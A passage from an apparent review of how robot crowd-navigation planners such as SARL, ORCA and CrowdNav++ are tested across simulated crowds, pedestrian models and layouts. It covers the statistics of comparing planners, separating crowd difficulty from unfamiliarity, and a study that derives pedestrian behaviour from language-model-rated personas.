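| Yao and colleagues | 20 people in 12 × 12 m | Same; some faster walkers; social-force pedestrians; groups | ORCA in training; ORCA and social force in tests | 1,250 per crowd | 3 | Draws, speeds, pedestrian model, grouping |
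| Gong and colleagues | 40 people in walled rooms up to 20 m across, with obstacles | Same; corridor; some faster walkers; social-force pedestrians; groups | ORCA in training; ORCA and social force in tests | 1,250 per crowd | Not stated | Draws, layout, speeds, pedestrian model, grouping |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 to 16 people in 3 × 3 m | 11 to 21 people | Hand-written rule, not named | 500 per density | Unclear | Draws, densities above 16 people |

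Zhou and colleagues tested their planner as the original SARL paper did, on new scenarios from the generator used in training. They also ran it in Gazebo, a simulator that models the robot's body and sensors more fully. ORCA moves the pedestrians there too, so the Gazebo runs are not an independent check.

Only Yao and colleagues clearly report separate training runs. Zhang and colleagues use five random seeds with 100 episodes each, but it isn't clear whether they trained a new network for each seed or only generated new test crowds. If they only generated new crowds, their error bars leave out the variation between training runs.

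Gong and colleagues tried three settings for their planner and reported the best of the three test scores, which makes the published score slightly too high. With 1,250 episodes and a success rate near 78%, the best of three equally good settings would score about one percentage point too high by chance. Their planner leads its closest rival, which they tuned in the same way, by 6.5 percentage points.

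### Why researchers reuse scenarios

The most obvious reason is that CrowdNav already provides working code for the crowd, the reward and several rival planners. Yao and colleagues describe it as one of the most widely adopted simulators for crowd navigation, and Gong and colleagues extended it to build their walled rooms.

Moving those rival planners to another simulator takes effort. Manso points out that they lack a standard interface, and some expect a list of people's positions while others expect raw sensor data. Gong and colleagues had this problem with HEIGHT, a recent planner that takes in obstacles as a cloud of measured points. They had to replace that input with a grid map, change the reward to suit person-following, and retrain the planner.

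Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, found that papers on animated crowds differed too much in their basic set-up for their results to be compared directly. Robot navigation has the same problem. ORCA's results show this clearly because it needs no training. When ORCA steered the robot among people who ignored it, it succeeded in 43% of episodes for Chen and colleagues (2018), 67.84% for Yao and colleagues, and 93.4% for Zhou and colleagues in their simpler scenario, even though all three used versions of CrowdNav. Zhou and colleagues gave ORCA a safety margin of 0.2 m, which may explain much of their higher figure.

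Planners with the same name can also differ. Zhang and colleagues trained SARL and LSTM-RL with the same learning algorithm as their own planner, so neither is the program that Chen and colleagues tested in 2018.

New scenarios cost something too, though more in labour than in computing. Yao and colleagues trained each network for 20 million steps. Their episodes last at most 50 seconds, so with CrowdNav's usual quarter-second steps a test of 1,250 episodes takes at most

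$$1{,}250 \times \frac{50}{0.25} = 250{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

or 1.25% of the training. Adding a test crowd is therefore cheap once somebody has written it. The work lies in writing the layout, choosing realistic speeds and densities, and checking that the simulated people don't get stuck. Training every rival again on a new crowd is far more expensive, but a test on an unfamiliar crowd doesn't require it.

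As a solution, Manso proposes a shared platform with varied scenarios, realistic human behaviour and rival planners already installed. Francis and colleagues (2025) also aim for common criteria in *Principles and guidelines for evaluating social robot navigation*.

### What a common test is good for

Reusing an established scenario helps researchers rank planners fairly, because researchers who invent their own test can choose one that suits their planner, perhaps without meaning to. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) warns that the lack of a standard leaves room for this kind of bias.

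A common test can also detect smaller differences, because every planner can face exactly the same episodes. Take an invented example in which planner A fails in 25 of 500 episodes and planner B in 35. If each planner had its own random draws, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, and a gap of 2 points could easily be luck. Now suppose that both planners ran the same 500 episodes and failed together in 23 of them. A then failed alone in 2 episodes and B failed alone in 12, and the standard error is

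$$\frac{\sqrt{2 + 12 - (12-2)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.0074$$

or about 0.7 points. The same gap is now fairly strong evidence that A is better than B on this crossing. The hard episodes hurt both planners and so largely cancel out.

This ranking can be right even if both planners would fail badly in other crowds.

The differing ORCA scores show that CrowdNav is not the same test in every paper. Authors change the number of people, the time limit and the safety margins, and then rerun the rival planners in their own version. Readers can compare planners within one paper's results table, but they generally can't safely compare success rates across papers. For that, authors would have to keep the original settings as one of their tests, even if they add others.

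### Which shifts recent papers add

The three papers from 2025 and 2026 all test outside the training conditions. Zhang and colleagues change only the number of people. Their tests with 17, 19 and 21 people exceed the training maximum of 16, and the densest test reaches 2.33 people per square metre. This isolates the effect of density well, but the people apparently follow the same rule throughout.

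In one test, Yao and colleagues raised the maximum speed of a fifth of the crowd to 2 m/s. In another, they moved every pedestrian with the social force model instead of ORCA, and in a third, they had pedestrians walk in tight groups. They also checked what happens when people start or stop avoiding the robot.

Gong and colleagues repeat the three changes of crowd and add a corridor 26 m long and 4.5 m wide. Two of their tests change more than one thing. The corridor holds 20 people where the training rooms held 40, and the groups walk in an open space, apparently without the obstacles present in training. If a planner does worse in the group test, the groups are probably the cause, since removing obstacles should make the task easier. Better results in the corridor could come from the layout or the smaller crowd.

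An unfamiliar crowd is not necessarily harder to navigate. Yao and colleagues plotted the paths of simulated ORCA and social-force pedestrians and found that the ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to one another. Most of the planners they compared succeeded more often among the social-force pedestrians, so the test provides little evidence of how the planners cope with more difficult pedestrians.

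The overlap between the two lists also makes it unclear whether the later planner's test crowds count as held out. Jianpeng Yao and Jiachen Li worked on both papers, so they knew from the earlier one how similar planners respond to faster walkers, social-force pedestrians and groups. Even if the later planner never trained on those crowds, they could have designed it with the earlier results in mind. Other research teams that adopt the same three shifts will gradually have the same problem.

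All the pedestrians in these simulated tests still follow rules that a programmer wrote. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test every possible shift and regard larger real-world experiments as the hardest test.

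## Experiments that train on one crowd and test on another

In 2023, Sigal and colleagues tested CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL, three planners that were already several years old. They trained each one on the usual circle crossing with five ORCA pedestrians, then tested it in four other settings. Two had about twice the usual floor area at the same density, and two kept the usual area but doubled the density to 0.2 people per square metre. Half of the settings were circle crossings and half were square crossings, in which people walk from one half of a square to random points in the other half and then stand still, so the robot has to go round them. ORCA moved some of the simulated people and the social force model moved the rest.

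Over 200 episodes, 50 in each setting, SARL reached its goal 83% of the time, CADRL 73% and LSTM-RL 56%. A robot steered by ORCA reached its goal only 36% of the time, although it had almost always done so in the original circle crossing.

Sigal and colleagues then retrained the planners on more varied crowds. In one version, some of the training pedestrians followed the social force model. In another, training switched from circle crossings to square crossings after 5,000 of the 10,000 episodes. The last version combined the two.

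| Training | SARL | CADRL | LSTM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle crossing, ORCA pedestrians | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Circle crossing, both pedestrian models | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Circle, then square, ORCA pedestrians | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Circle, then square, both models in the second half | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The main result is SARL's improvement from 0.83 to 0.95. With 200 test episodes each, the 95% intervals are about 0.77 to 0.88 and 0.91 to 0.97, so luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain the difference. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the table has only one result for each planner and kind of training. Adding social-force pedestrians alone barely changed SARL's score, and adding square crossings alone lowered it slightly, but adding both raised it by 12 points. The two additions may help only in combination, or one training run may have gone unusually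 well.

Varied training did little for CADRL and hurt LSTM-RL in two of the three versions. After training on circles and then squares, LSTM-RL collided as often as before, in 38% of episodes, but now also ran out of time in 37%. Sigal and colleagues suggest that SARL has the capacity to learn from varied experience and the other two don't. This explanation fits the figures, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

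The paper illustrates the change in SARL with one dense square crossing. The standard version gave high values to driving at full speed through a dense part of the crowd, and it hit someone three seconds later. The version with the most varied training gave its options more even values and headed toward an area that was about to empty.

### Harder crowds and unfamiliar crowds

The drop in the new settings is evidence that scores from the circle crossing are poor predictors of performance in other crowds. It is weaker evidence that the planners fail because the crowds are unfamiliar, since a crowd twice as dense would be harder for any robot, including one trained in it.

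The two effects can be separated with one more planner. Let $J_{A \to B}$ be the success rate of a planner trained on crowd $A$ and tested on crowd $B$. The drop from $A$ to $B$ is then

$$J_{A \to A} - J_{A \to B} = \underbrace{(J_{A \to A} - J_{B \to B})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(J_{B \to B} - J_{A \to B})}_{\text{unfamiliarity}}$$

The extra planner is trained on $B$. If it also does badly in $B$, the crowd is hard. If it does well there, the first planner fails because it never trained on such a crowd.

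The map experiments by Jestel and colleagues include the scores needed to separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. Their policy trained on sparse maps scored 99.5% on sparse maps but only 3.3% in mazes, a drop of 96.2 points. The policy trained on mazes scored 75.1% in mazes. This is 24.4 points below 99.5%, so that much of the drop is due to mazes being harder, and the remaining 71.8 points are due to the first policy being unfamiliar with them.

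The split is reliable only if the extra planner, the one trained on crowd $B$, is trained well. If the training method works poorly on $B$, then $J_{B \to B}$ is low and the crowd looks harder than it is. The planner trained on $B$ therefore needs as much training time as the other planner, and preferably several training runs.

Sigal and colleagues did not train a planner on the four test settings, but their best SARL partly shows how well such a planner could do. It scored 0.95 without having trained on crowds that large or that dense, so the settings can't be very hard for a suitably trained SARL network. This suggests that much of standard SARL's failure rate was avoidable.

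SARL's score of 0.95 after varied training does not show that such training prepares a planner for unfamiliar people, because the same two pedestrian models moved the people in the varied training and in the test. Only the size or density of the crowd was new to this version, whereas standard SARL had not trained on the square crossings or the social-force pedestrians either. Part of the advantage from varied training may therefore come from having trained on more of the test conditions. A fairer comparison would keep the layout and density the same but move the test pedestrians with a model that neither version had trained on.

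Testing an untrained planner takes less work but gives a rougher measure of a crowd's difficulty. The planner has learned nothing from any crowd, so if its score drops, the crowd has presumably become harder for it. The ORCA robot shows the limits of this measure. ORCA was never trained on a crowd, but its designers built in the assumption that others would share the work of avoiding collisions, and the mixed crowd broke that assumption.

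### People who ignore the robot

For one change of crowd, Yao and colleagues report all the scores needed to separate the effect of a harder crowd from the effect of an unfamiliar one. They trained their planner in two versions of the same simulation, one in which people could not see the robot and one in which they avoided it. They then tested both resulting planners in both crowds, with three training runs for each planner. The table gives success rates in per cent.

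| | Tested among people who ignore the robot | Tested among people who avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained among people who ignore the robot | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| Trained among people who avoid it | 50.5 | 99.1 |

The planner trained among considerate people did very well in that crowd, but it hit somebody in almost half of its episodes when people stopped making room for it. Its success rate fell by 48.6 points. Only 2.1 of those points come from the inattentive crowd being harder, because a planner trained in that crowd succeeded in 96.9% of episodes there. The other 46.5 points come from the crowd being unfamiliar. Results varied by less than one point between training runs, so an unlucky run does not explain the drop.

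Fresh draws from the considerate crowd would not have revealed this, since everyone in it helped.

In the reverse transfer, the planner trained among people who ignored it did even better among people who avoided it, and its collision rate fell from 2.9% to 0.08%. Yao and colleagues conclude that training with an invisible robot is safer because some real pedestrians will be looking at their phones, and the evidence on collisions supports this.

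The cross-test measures only success and collisions, so it can't resolve the older concern about long detours. It also doesn't show whether the robot and pedestrian both swerve the same way and then hesitate, which roboticists call a reciprocal dance. A robot can do this at every encounter and still arrive on time. Testing a crowd in which, say, four people in five respond to the robot would also help, because a real pavement is probably closer to that than to either extreme.

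### Faster walkers, gentler walkers and groups

For their main results, Yao and colleagues trained a robot among ORCA pedestrians who ignored it, then tested it in crowds with some faster walkers, with social-force pedestrians, or with groups. The faster walkers could reach twice the robot's top speed. The table shows the success rate in the training crowd and how many percentage points it changed in each new crowd.

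| Robot's planner | Training crowd (%) | Some faster walkers | Social-force pedestrians | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 15.6 | −3.4 | −3.5 | −13.0 |
| ORCA | 67.8 | −7.5 | +24.7 | −18.4 |
| Model-predictive control | 73.8 | −24.0 | +16.0 | −4.6 |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1 | −19.4 | +2.2 | −13.4 |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1 | −12.9 | +6.4 | −4.3 |
| Yao's network, no error bounds | 92.7 | −18.5 | +3.0 | −21.6 |
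| Yao's network, error bounds as input only | 94.1 | −17.1 | +3.3 | −11.0 |
| Full method, straight-line prediction | 96.0 | −9.0 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Full method, learned prediction | 96.9 | −9.8 | +2.0 | −2.8 |

The top three are not trained by reinforcement learning. Model-predictive control plans the best short path ahead, takes the first step and plans again. SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++ are reinforcement-learning planners from 2023.

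Eight of the nine planners did better among the social-force pedestrians. (According to the paper's text, all nine did, but in its table the social-force robot did slightly worse.) ORCA and model-predictive control improved the most. Neither had a learned policy that could overfit to the training crowd, so the new crowd must have been easier to get through. The trained planners had less room to improve, because most of them already succeeded about nine times in ten.

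Failure rates give a fairer comparison. ORCA's failures fell by 77% and model-predictive control's by 61%, compared with 20% for SafeCrowdNav and 66% for the full method with learned prediction. Some trained planners may have benefited less from the easier crowd because they had never trained in it. Confirming that would require testing a planner trained among social-force pedestrians.

Every planner did worse in the crowd with faster walkers. People who ignore the robot and move at twice its speed will sometimes reach it whatever it does, so part of that drop is probably unavoidable. Groups affected planners very unevenly. CrowdNav++ lost only 4.3 points on average, but the standard deviation between its three training runs was 15 points, so some of its networks evidently handled groups far better than others. A study with only one training run could therefore have found that CrowdNav++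 handled groups well or that it handled them badly.

The full method loses least to groups and, among the trained planners, least to faster walkers. It predicts where each person will be over the next five steps and keeps a running bound on how wrong those predictions are. The method behind this, adaptive conformal inference, needs no model of why people move as they do:

$$\hat\delta_t = \hat\delta_{t-1} - \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

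Here $\hat\delta_t$ is the bound in metres, $\gamma$ sets how fast it adapts, and $e_t$ is 1 if the latest prediction error exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, each miss widens the bound by 9 cm and each hit narrows it by 1 cm, so it settles where about one prediction in ten misses. If people start to move erratically, misses become more frequent and the bound grows within a few steps. Yao and colleagues run three copies of this update with different values of $\gamma$ and favour whichever has recently done best.

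The planner receives these bounds as input. During training, it also has to keep its total intrusion into the uncertain areas around people near a fixed limit. With faster walkers, the input alone raised the success rate only from 74.2% to 77.0%, while adding the limit raised it to 87.2%.

That may show that the planner handles unfamiliar people well, or just that it is cautious. In the training crowd, the full method with learned prediction took 17.5 seconds to reach the goal, while the same network without bounds took 12.9. When Yao and colleagues relaxed the limit until the robot took 13.0 seconds, success fell to 93.8%, about the same as for the version that used bounds only as input, which took 13.4 seconds. They compared limits in only one crowd, apparently the training one. A useful control would give the plain planner a larger fixed safety margin, so that it is as slow as the full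 method, and then test both among the faster walkers. If the full method still did better, the advantage would come from the way its bounds adapt.

### More people than in training

Zhang and colleagues changed only the number of people, training with 11 to 16 and testing with up to 21. Their main score, safe success, is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal without touching anyone. The table gives safe success in per cent and density in people per square metre.

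| Planner | 11 people (1.22) | 15 people (1.67) | 17 people (1.89) | 21 people (2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's planner | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 86.4 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
| Social force | 42.6 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 12.0 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 9.8 |

DS-RNN is a 2021 planner that uses recurrent networks to follow how people move relative to the robot.

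SARL succeeded in fewer than half of its episodes in this arena with 11 people, which is well within its training range. Unfamiliar conditions therefore don't explain most of the failures behind its 9.8% success rate. Zhang and colleagues trained SARL with their own learning algorithm and settings, which may suit it badly.

ORCA, which was never trained on any density, lost 18.0 points when the crowd grew from 15 to 21 people, so greater difficulty alone could cause a loss that large. LSTM-RL lost 11.0 points and Zhang's planner lost 8.4, so there is no sign here that unfamiliarity hurt either of them. SARL and DS-RNN each lost 24.2 points from a much lower start, so unfamiliarity may have added to their problems.

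Sigal and colleagues blamed LSTM-RL's poor results on its processing of people in order of distance, which they thought would not work in more challenging crowds. LSTM-RL's score in this sweep also casts doubt on that explanation, because a planner of the same general kind does far better than SARL in much denser crowds. This planner is a different program with a different learning algorithm and input, so those choices may matter more than the type of network.

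The clearest evidence of unfamiliarity comes from changing the planner's input. The network has a fixed number of slots, each holding one person's position and speed, sorted from nearest to farthest. Empty slots hold a constant that means "far away". Zhang's planner caps the number of slots it fills, however many people are present. In a variant without this cap, every person gets a slot.

| Variant | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
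|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cap | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| Without the cap | 96.2 | 94.8 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

The crowds are the same in both rows, so difficulty can't explain the gap of 68.6 points at 17 people. The likely cause is a routine step that rescales each input by its average and spread during training. Training crowds had at most 16 people, so the seventeenth slot was always empty and its value never varied. When a real person fills that slot, the rescaled number falls far outside anything the network has received before. This ruins the planner's performance, even though that person is the farthest from the robot and hardly matters to its next move.

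The two variants score exactly the same up to 15 people, presumably because the cap has no effect until the crowd exceeds the training maximum. The failure comes from how the program represents a crowd, not from how people behave, and finding it takes only one or two people more than the training maximum.

Zhang and colleagues also measured freezing, defined as the share of time steps in which the robot moves more slowly than a set threshold. Their planner stayed below 1% at every density, while ORCA's freezing rate rose as the crowd became denser. SARL and DS-RNN froze more and also collided often. However, the measure counts any near-stop as freezing, even though stopping to let somebody pass is often right.

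A very low freezing rate is not necessarily good in such a dense crowd, and a robot that stopped more often might be preferable. In this simulation, a collision does not end the episode. Zhang's planner reached its goal in more than 98% of episodes with 21 people, but only 86.4% were free of collisions, so in at least 11.6% of episodes it hit someone and still reached the goal.

### Two simple robots

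According to Sigal and colleagues, a survey by Mavrogiannis and colleagues included a small experiment with a very simple planner that drove straight toward its goal and stopped whenever a pedestrian came too close. It reached the goal faster than robots steered by ORCA. Mavrogiannis and colleagues took this as a sign that ORCA crowds represent the real world poorly. When everyone else steps aside, a robot can do well by relying on them to avoid it.

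Van Der Meer and colleagues reused this robot, with a stopping distance of 20 cm, and added an even simpler one from the same survey, a blind planner that drives straight toward its goal at constant speed without reacting to people. They compared these two and ORCA with trained planners in the largest cross-test of pedestrian models covered here.

They trained CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL in nine settings each, combining three pedestrian models with three scenarios. The pedestrian models were ORCA, the social force model and the headed social force model, which takes into account the way people face and so limits sideways and backward steps. The scenarios were a circle crossing of 7 m radius, a 14 by 3 m strip in which people stream towards the robot, and a random mixture of the two. That gave 27 trained policies. Each policy then went through six test settings, made up of the two basic scenarios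 and the three pedestrian models, with 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 people and 100 trials for each combination:

$$27 \times 6 \times 5 \times 100 = 81{,}000 \text{ trials}$$

SARL and LSTM-RL had trained with five people and CADRL with one, so most tests were also more crowded than the training.

SARL succeeded in nearly 100% of trials, regardless of the crowd's size or the model that moved the people. The untrained robots did clearly worse, and their success rates fell as the crowd grew. ORCA and the stop-when-close robot also slowed down much more than SARL in larger crowds. These results suggest that reinforcement learning adds something that a simple rule does not, at least in these simulations.

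The social-force crowd was the hardest for the untrained robots, which failed most often there, less often among headed pedestrians, and least often among ORCA pedestrians. In Yao's tests, the social-force crowd was instead the easier one for nearly every planner, including ORCA.

The most plausible reason is that pedestrians could see the robot in Van Der Meer's tests but not in Yao's. ORCA pedestrians are very good at avoiding anyone they take into account. If they ignore the robot, it has to cope with the sharper turns and closer passes they make around one another. The two studies also differ in layout, density and walking speeds, so this explanation remains a guess. Running Yao's ORCA robot in both crowds, with the robot visible in some runs and invisible in others, would test it.

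### How much of the safety comes from the pedestrians

In the study by Van Der Meer and colleagues, the trained policies hit no one in 81,000 trials, and all their failures were time-outs. This is surprising because standard SARL had a collision rate of 17% and LSTM-RL 38% in Sigal's test settings, where average densities were similar to those in the fuller circle crossings.

The robot was invisible to pedestrians during training and visible to them during testing, so each policy learned among people who never made room for it and was tested among people who always did. In Yao's cross-test, such a switch removed about 97% of the planner's collisions. If Van Der Meer's policies would have collided in a few per cent of trials among people who ignored the robot, pedestrians who made room could have reduced that rate to almost zero.

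The simulated people also react faster than any real pedestrian could. The simulation updates their movement every 0.01 seconds to calculate their paths accurately, while the robot chooses a movement only every 0.25 seconds. Simulated people can therefore correct their course 25 times between the robot's decisions.

But courtesy can't be the whole explanation, because the blind planner drove among the same attentive people and often failed. It needs about 14 seconds to cross the 14 m circle at its top speed of 1 m/s, and the time limit is 50 seconds, so it could hardly have run out of time and its failures must have been collisions. Since the pedestrians did not reliably prevent collisions with a robot that made no effort to avoid them, the trained policies must have done some of the avoiding themselves.

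We can't tell how much the people in the crowd helped by avoiding the robot without running the 27 policies again with the robot invisible to them. Chen and colleagues' original SARL had no collisions among five people who ignored it, so it may need little help in a thin crowd. There is no such result for 25 people.

Other differences from Sigal's experiment may have contributed. Van Der Meer and colleagues gave everyone the same radius and top speed, whereas Sigal and colleagues varied both. In each of Van Der Meer's tests, all the pedestrians also followed the same model. Sigal's test crowds mixed ORCA pedestrians with social-force pedestrians, who did not follow ORCA's rule, and people standing at their goals blocked the way.

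The total of 81,000 trials also makes the result for any one planner and crowd look more certain than it is. Each combination had 100 trials, so a planner that never collided in them could still have a true collision rate of nearly 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Changing the pedestrian model in training and in testing

Van Der Meer and colleagues conclude that the pedestrian model matters more in training than in testing. They compared SARL policies trained on the mixture of scenarios. Changing the pedestrian model in the test made almost no difference to path length, time, distance from people or smoothness of movement, while changing it in training made much more. The policy trained with headed pedestrians took the shortest and fastest paths. The one trained with social-force pedestrians kept the greatest distance from people and moved most smoothly, and the one trained with ORCA did worst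 on both distance and smoothness, especially in large crowds.

The first half of the conclusion is useful to anyone who trains a planner, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. Each setting appears to have had only one training run, so each of the three groups in this comparison rests on a single network, and some of the difference between them could be ordinary variation between runs. The pedestrian model also steered the robot in the 3,000 demonstrations from which each policy first learned, so a policy trained with ORCA started by imitating an ORCA robot. It may have picked up its abrupt movements from the demonstrations rather than from the crowd.

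The finding that the test model matters little holds only for the models they compared. In all three, pedestrians avoid the robot. When Yao and colleagues changed whether pedestrians avoided the robot at all, one planner's success rate fell by half. Success rates near 100% also leave little room for differences.

Van Der Meer and colleagues also measured transfer directly by dividing each policy's score with an unfamiliar pedestrian model by its score with the model it had trained on. Policies trained with either force-based model stayed farther from pedestrians and moved more smoothly in ORCA crowds than in their own. The policy trained with ORCA moved less smoothly in force-based crowds than in its own. The researchers infer that training with force-based models generalises better.

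Such ratios, like the generalisation gap, mix the policy's weaknesses with the difficulty of the crowd. The researchers say ORCA crowds are the easiest, so a policy should do better when it moves into one and worse when it leaves one. Suppose policy F stays more than 50 cm from people 60% of the time in the force-based crowd it trained in and 72% of the time among ORCA pedestrians, a ratio of 1.2. Policy O does so 80% of the time in the ORCA crowd it trained in and 76% of the time in the force-based one, a ratio of 0.95. F has the better ratio, even though O keeps its distance more often in both crowds.

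Comparing different policies in the *same* crowd avoids the problem. The results averaged over all test models make this comparison, and the policy trained with social-force pedestrians does better on distance and smoothness. These averages give some support to the researchers' preference for force-based training, but the ratios do not.

They suggest training with headed pedestrians in several scenarios, then testing with ORCA and social-force pedestrians and in new scenarios. This would clearly improve on testing with the training model alone, but it would still leave out people who don't respond to the robot.

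### New layouts and obstacles

Changing the layout affected success more than changing the pedestrian model. SARL policies trained on the circle crossing performed perfectly against the oncoming stream. Those trained on the stream kept further from people in the circle crossing but sometimes ran out of time. Van Der Meer and colleagues think these policies had learned in the stream's crowded strip to stay clear of everyone, even when that meant not reaching the goal.

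The researchers also tested the policies in three scenarios that none had trained on: crossing a stream of people from the side, passing through a standing group, and crossing a circle in which people keep choosing random new goals. Policies trained on the mixture of scenarios succeeded most often, and those trained on only one did worse than they had in the two basic scenarios.

This is better evidence for varied training than Sigal's result. The test layouts were new to every policy, and all policies faced the same crowds, so neither practice on the test nor layout difficulty can explain why the mixture did better. However, the people in these tests all followed the headed model, which a third of the policies had trained with, so the result is evidence about new layouts more than about new kinds of people.

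In their last change of layout, Van Der Meer and colleagues added three round obstacles to the circle crossing, and a SARL policy trained without obstacles succeeded in every case. In *CrowdSim++* (2025), Rosano, Leocata and colleagues extended CrowdNav with rectangular obstacles and floor plans of real buildings. They found, however, that planners trained in simpler surroundings had limited success in more complex layouts. Planners trained among both people and obstacles did better.

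Differences between the obstacles partly explain the disagreement. Van Der Meer's obstacles covered 6 to 14 square metres of a circle with an area of about 154 square metres, or 4% to 9% of the floor. Those in CrowdSim++ have sides of 3 to 6 m in a 10 by 10 m room, so three of them cover at least 27% of it. Small round obstacles, unlike walls, are also much like people standing still, which a crowd planner can already represent.

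Rosano and colleagues also tested robots that could detect people but not obstacles. These robots did poorly even after training in surroundings like those of the test. Adding a laser scanner let them avoid both people and obstacles. Without the scanner, the robot has a low $J_{B \to B}$, which could be mistaken for a sign that the layout is too difficult. More varied training would not have helped much, because the robot's input contained no information about where the walls were.

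## Experiments that change the pedestrians and compare planner rankings

A developer choosing between two planners can tolerate lower scores in a new crowd, as long as the same planner still scores higher. If the ranking depends on the pedestrians, a developer who compares the planners in one crowd can choose the wrong one for another.

In September 2026, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (*PopNavShift*) changed how the simulated people behave while keeping the layouts, starting positions and robots the same. They then counted how often two planners swapped places in the ranking.

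### From a written persona to a walking pedestrian

The pedestrians start as personas, which are structured text descriptions of people. Tan and colleagues sampled 600 from a public collection of about a million. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026, *MatrAIx*) built the collection to test chatbots, websites and apps, not to study walking. They derived about 60% of it from material by or about real people, such as product reviews, surveys and biographies, although Tan and colleagues call the records synthetic.

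The prompt gives Google's language model Gemini 3.7 Flash the parts of each record that cover factors such as time pressure, attitude to risk, patience, trust in technology and mobility, but leaves out demographic details. The model answers eight questions about meeting a robot, which vary the direction of approach, the free space, the crowding and the robot's behaviour. Each answer is one of six actions: continue, slow, stop, yield, pass or detour. The model also rates the persona on seven five-level scales, such as preferred clearance, willingness to wait and urgency.

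Fixed formulas turn these answers into seven motion parameters. Each rating becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the formulas combine ratings and actions into a value $z$ between 0 and 1 for each parameter. The last step places $z$ within a physical range from $\ell$ to $h$:

$$\theta = \ell + z\,(h - \ell)$$

Preferred speed ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 m/s, preferred clearance around the robot from 0.3 to 1.2 m, reaction delay from 0.15 to 1.2 seconds, and the distance at which a person starts to detour from 1 to 4 m. The other three parameters are avoidance strength, readiness to yield and willingness to use small gaps. A clearance rating of 0.75 gives a persona a preferred clearance of $0.3 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.975$ m. Personas with mobility limitations also have a speed cap.

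During an episode, the program projects the paths of the pedestrian and the robot four seconds ahead. If the two would come too close, the pedestrian slows down according to their readiness to yield, then steers to one side once the robot is within the detour distance. ORCA computes the resulting movement.

### Eight populations and 7,488 robot runs

The researchers formed eight populations from these profiles, some of which share members.

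| Population | Who is in it | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | One profile with the median of every parameter | 1 |
| Mixed | Everyone | 600 |
| High time pressure | Records that mention a deadline or an emergency | 49 |
| Mobility support | Records that mention a need for mobility support | 45 |
| High caution | Roughly the most cautious quarter | 170 |
| Low robot trust | Low or very low trust in robots | 197 |
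| Matched base | Records with no rush or moderate time pressure | 202 |
| Matched deadline | The same 202 records, with time pressure set to a deadline | 202 |

The last two crowds make up the main experiment. Tan and colleagues changed one field in each record and asked the language model the eight questions again. Every pedestrian in the deadline crowd has an unhurried counterpart who starts in the same place, so the two crowds don't differ in which personas happened to be drawn.

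Tan and colleagues chose to vary time pressure partly because of an experiment in which sixty people crossed a simulated road, reported in *Impacts of visual and cognitive distractions and time pressure on pedestrian crossing* (Tian, Markkula and Wei, 2022). According to Tan and colleagues, people under time pressure changed their crossing speed and the gaps in traffic they accepted. This makes time pressure reasonable to vary, but those people were avoiding cars, and Tan and colleagues did not use the measurements to set their pedestrians' parameters.

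The episodes cover a two-way pavement, a crossing, a bottleneck, a fixed obstruction and a head-on meeting. The first four come in four widths from 1.8 to 4.2 m, three densities from 0.06 to 0.20 people per square metre, and two robot speeds. The head-on meeting has one pedestrian and therefore only one density. That gives

$$4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 + 4 \times 2 = 104 \text{ test cells}$$

Each cell has three variants with different starting positions and walking directions, for 312 episodes. Running every episode with eight populations and three planners takes 7,488 robot runs. Another 2,496 runs have no robot.

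All three planners are hand-written. The reactive planner looks two seconds ahead and changes course only when a conflict is close. The early-yielding planner looks 4.5 seconds ahead, pulls aside and waits for people to pass. The third planner is ORCA.

### Pedestrian delay and ranking reversals

Tan and colleagues use the runs without a robot to measure what the robot costs each pedestrian $j$:

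$$\Delta T_j = T_j^{\text{robot}} - T_j^{\text{no robot}}$$

Both times come from the same episode and motion profile, so a hurried pedestrian is compared with themselves, and their higher walking speed doesn't count as a smaller delay. The formula requires the pedestrian to finish both runs, so it leaves out the rare cases in which the robot blocks someone until time runs out.

Mean delay is the average of $\Delta T_j$ over all pedestrians in a test cell's three variants. Worst-decile delay is the average over only the tenth with the largest delays, rounded up to a whole number of pedestrians. A head-on cell has three pedestrians in total, so its worst-decile delay is the longest of the three delays.

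A ranking reversal occurs when one planner beats another with one population but loses to it with a different population in the same cell. Differences of up to 0.02 seconds in delay or 0.05 seconds in robot travel time count as ties, and the reversal rates exclude them.

Take an invented corridor with two pedestrians. Planner A pulls aside early, and planner B keeps going until a conflict is near.

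| Crowd | Planner | Robot's time | Pedestrians' times without robot | Pedestrians' times with robot | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | A | 25 s | 10 s, 10 s | 10.8 s, 11.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Relaxed | B | 20 s | 10 s, 10 s | 11.0 s, 12.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Hurried | A | 26 s | 8 s, 8 s | 9.4 s, 9.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Hurried | B | 20 s | 8 s, 8 s | 8.6 s, 9.4 s | 1.0 s |

Planner A delays relaxed pedestrians less than planner B does, but it delays hurried pedestrians more, so the ranking by mean delay reverses. B's robot is faster in both crowds, so the ranking by robot travel time does not change.

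### The same people in a hurry

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the ranking reversed.

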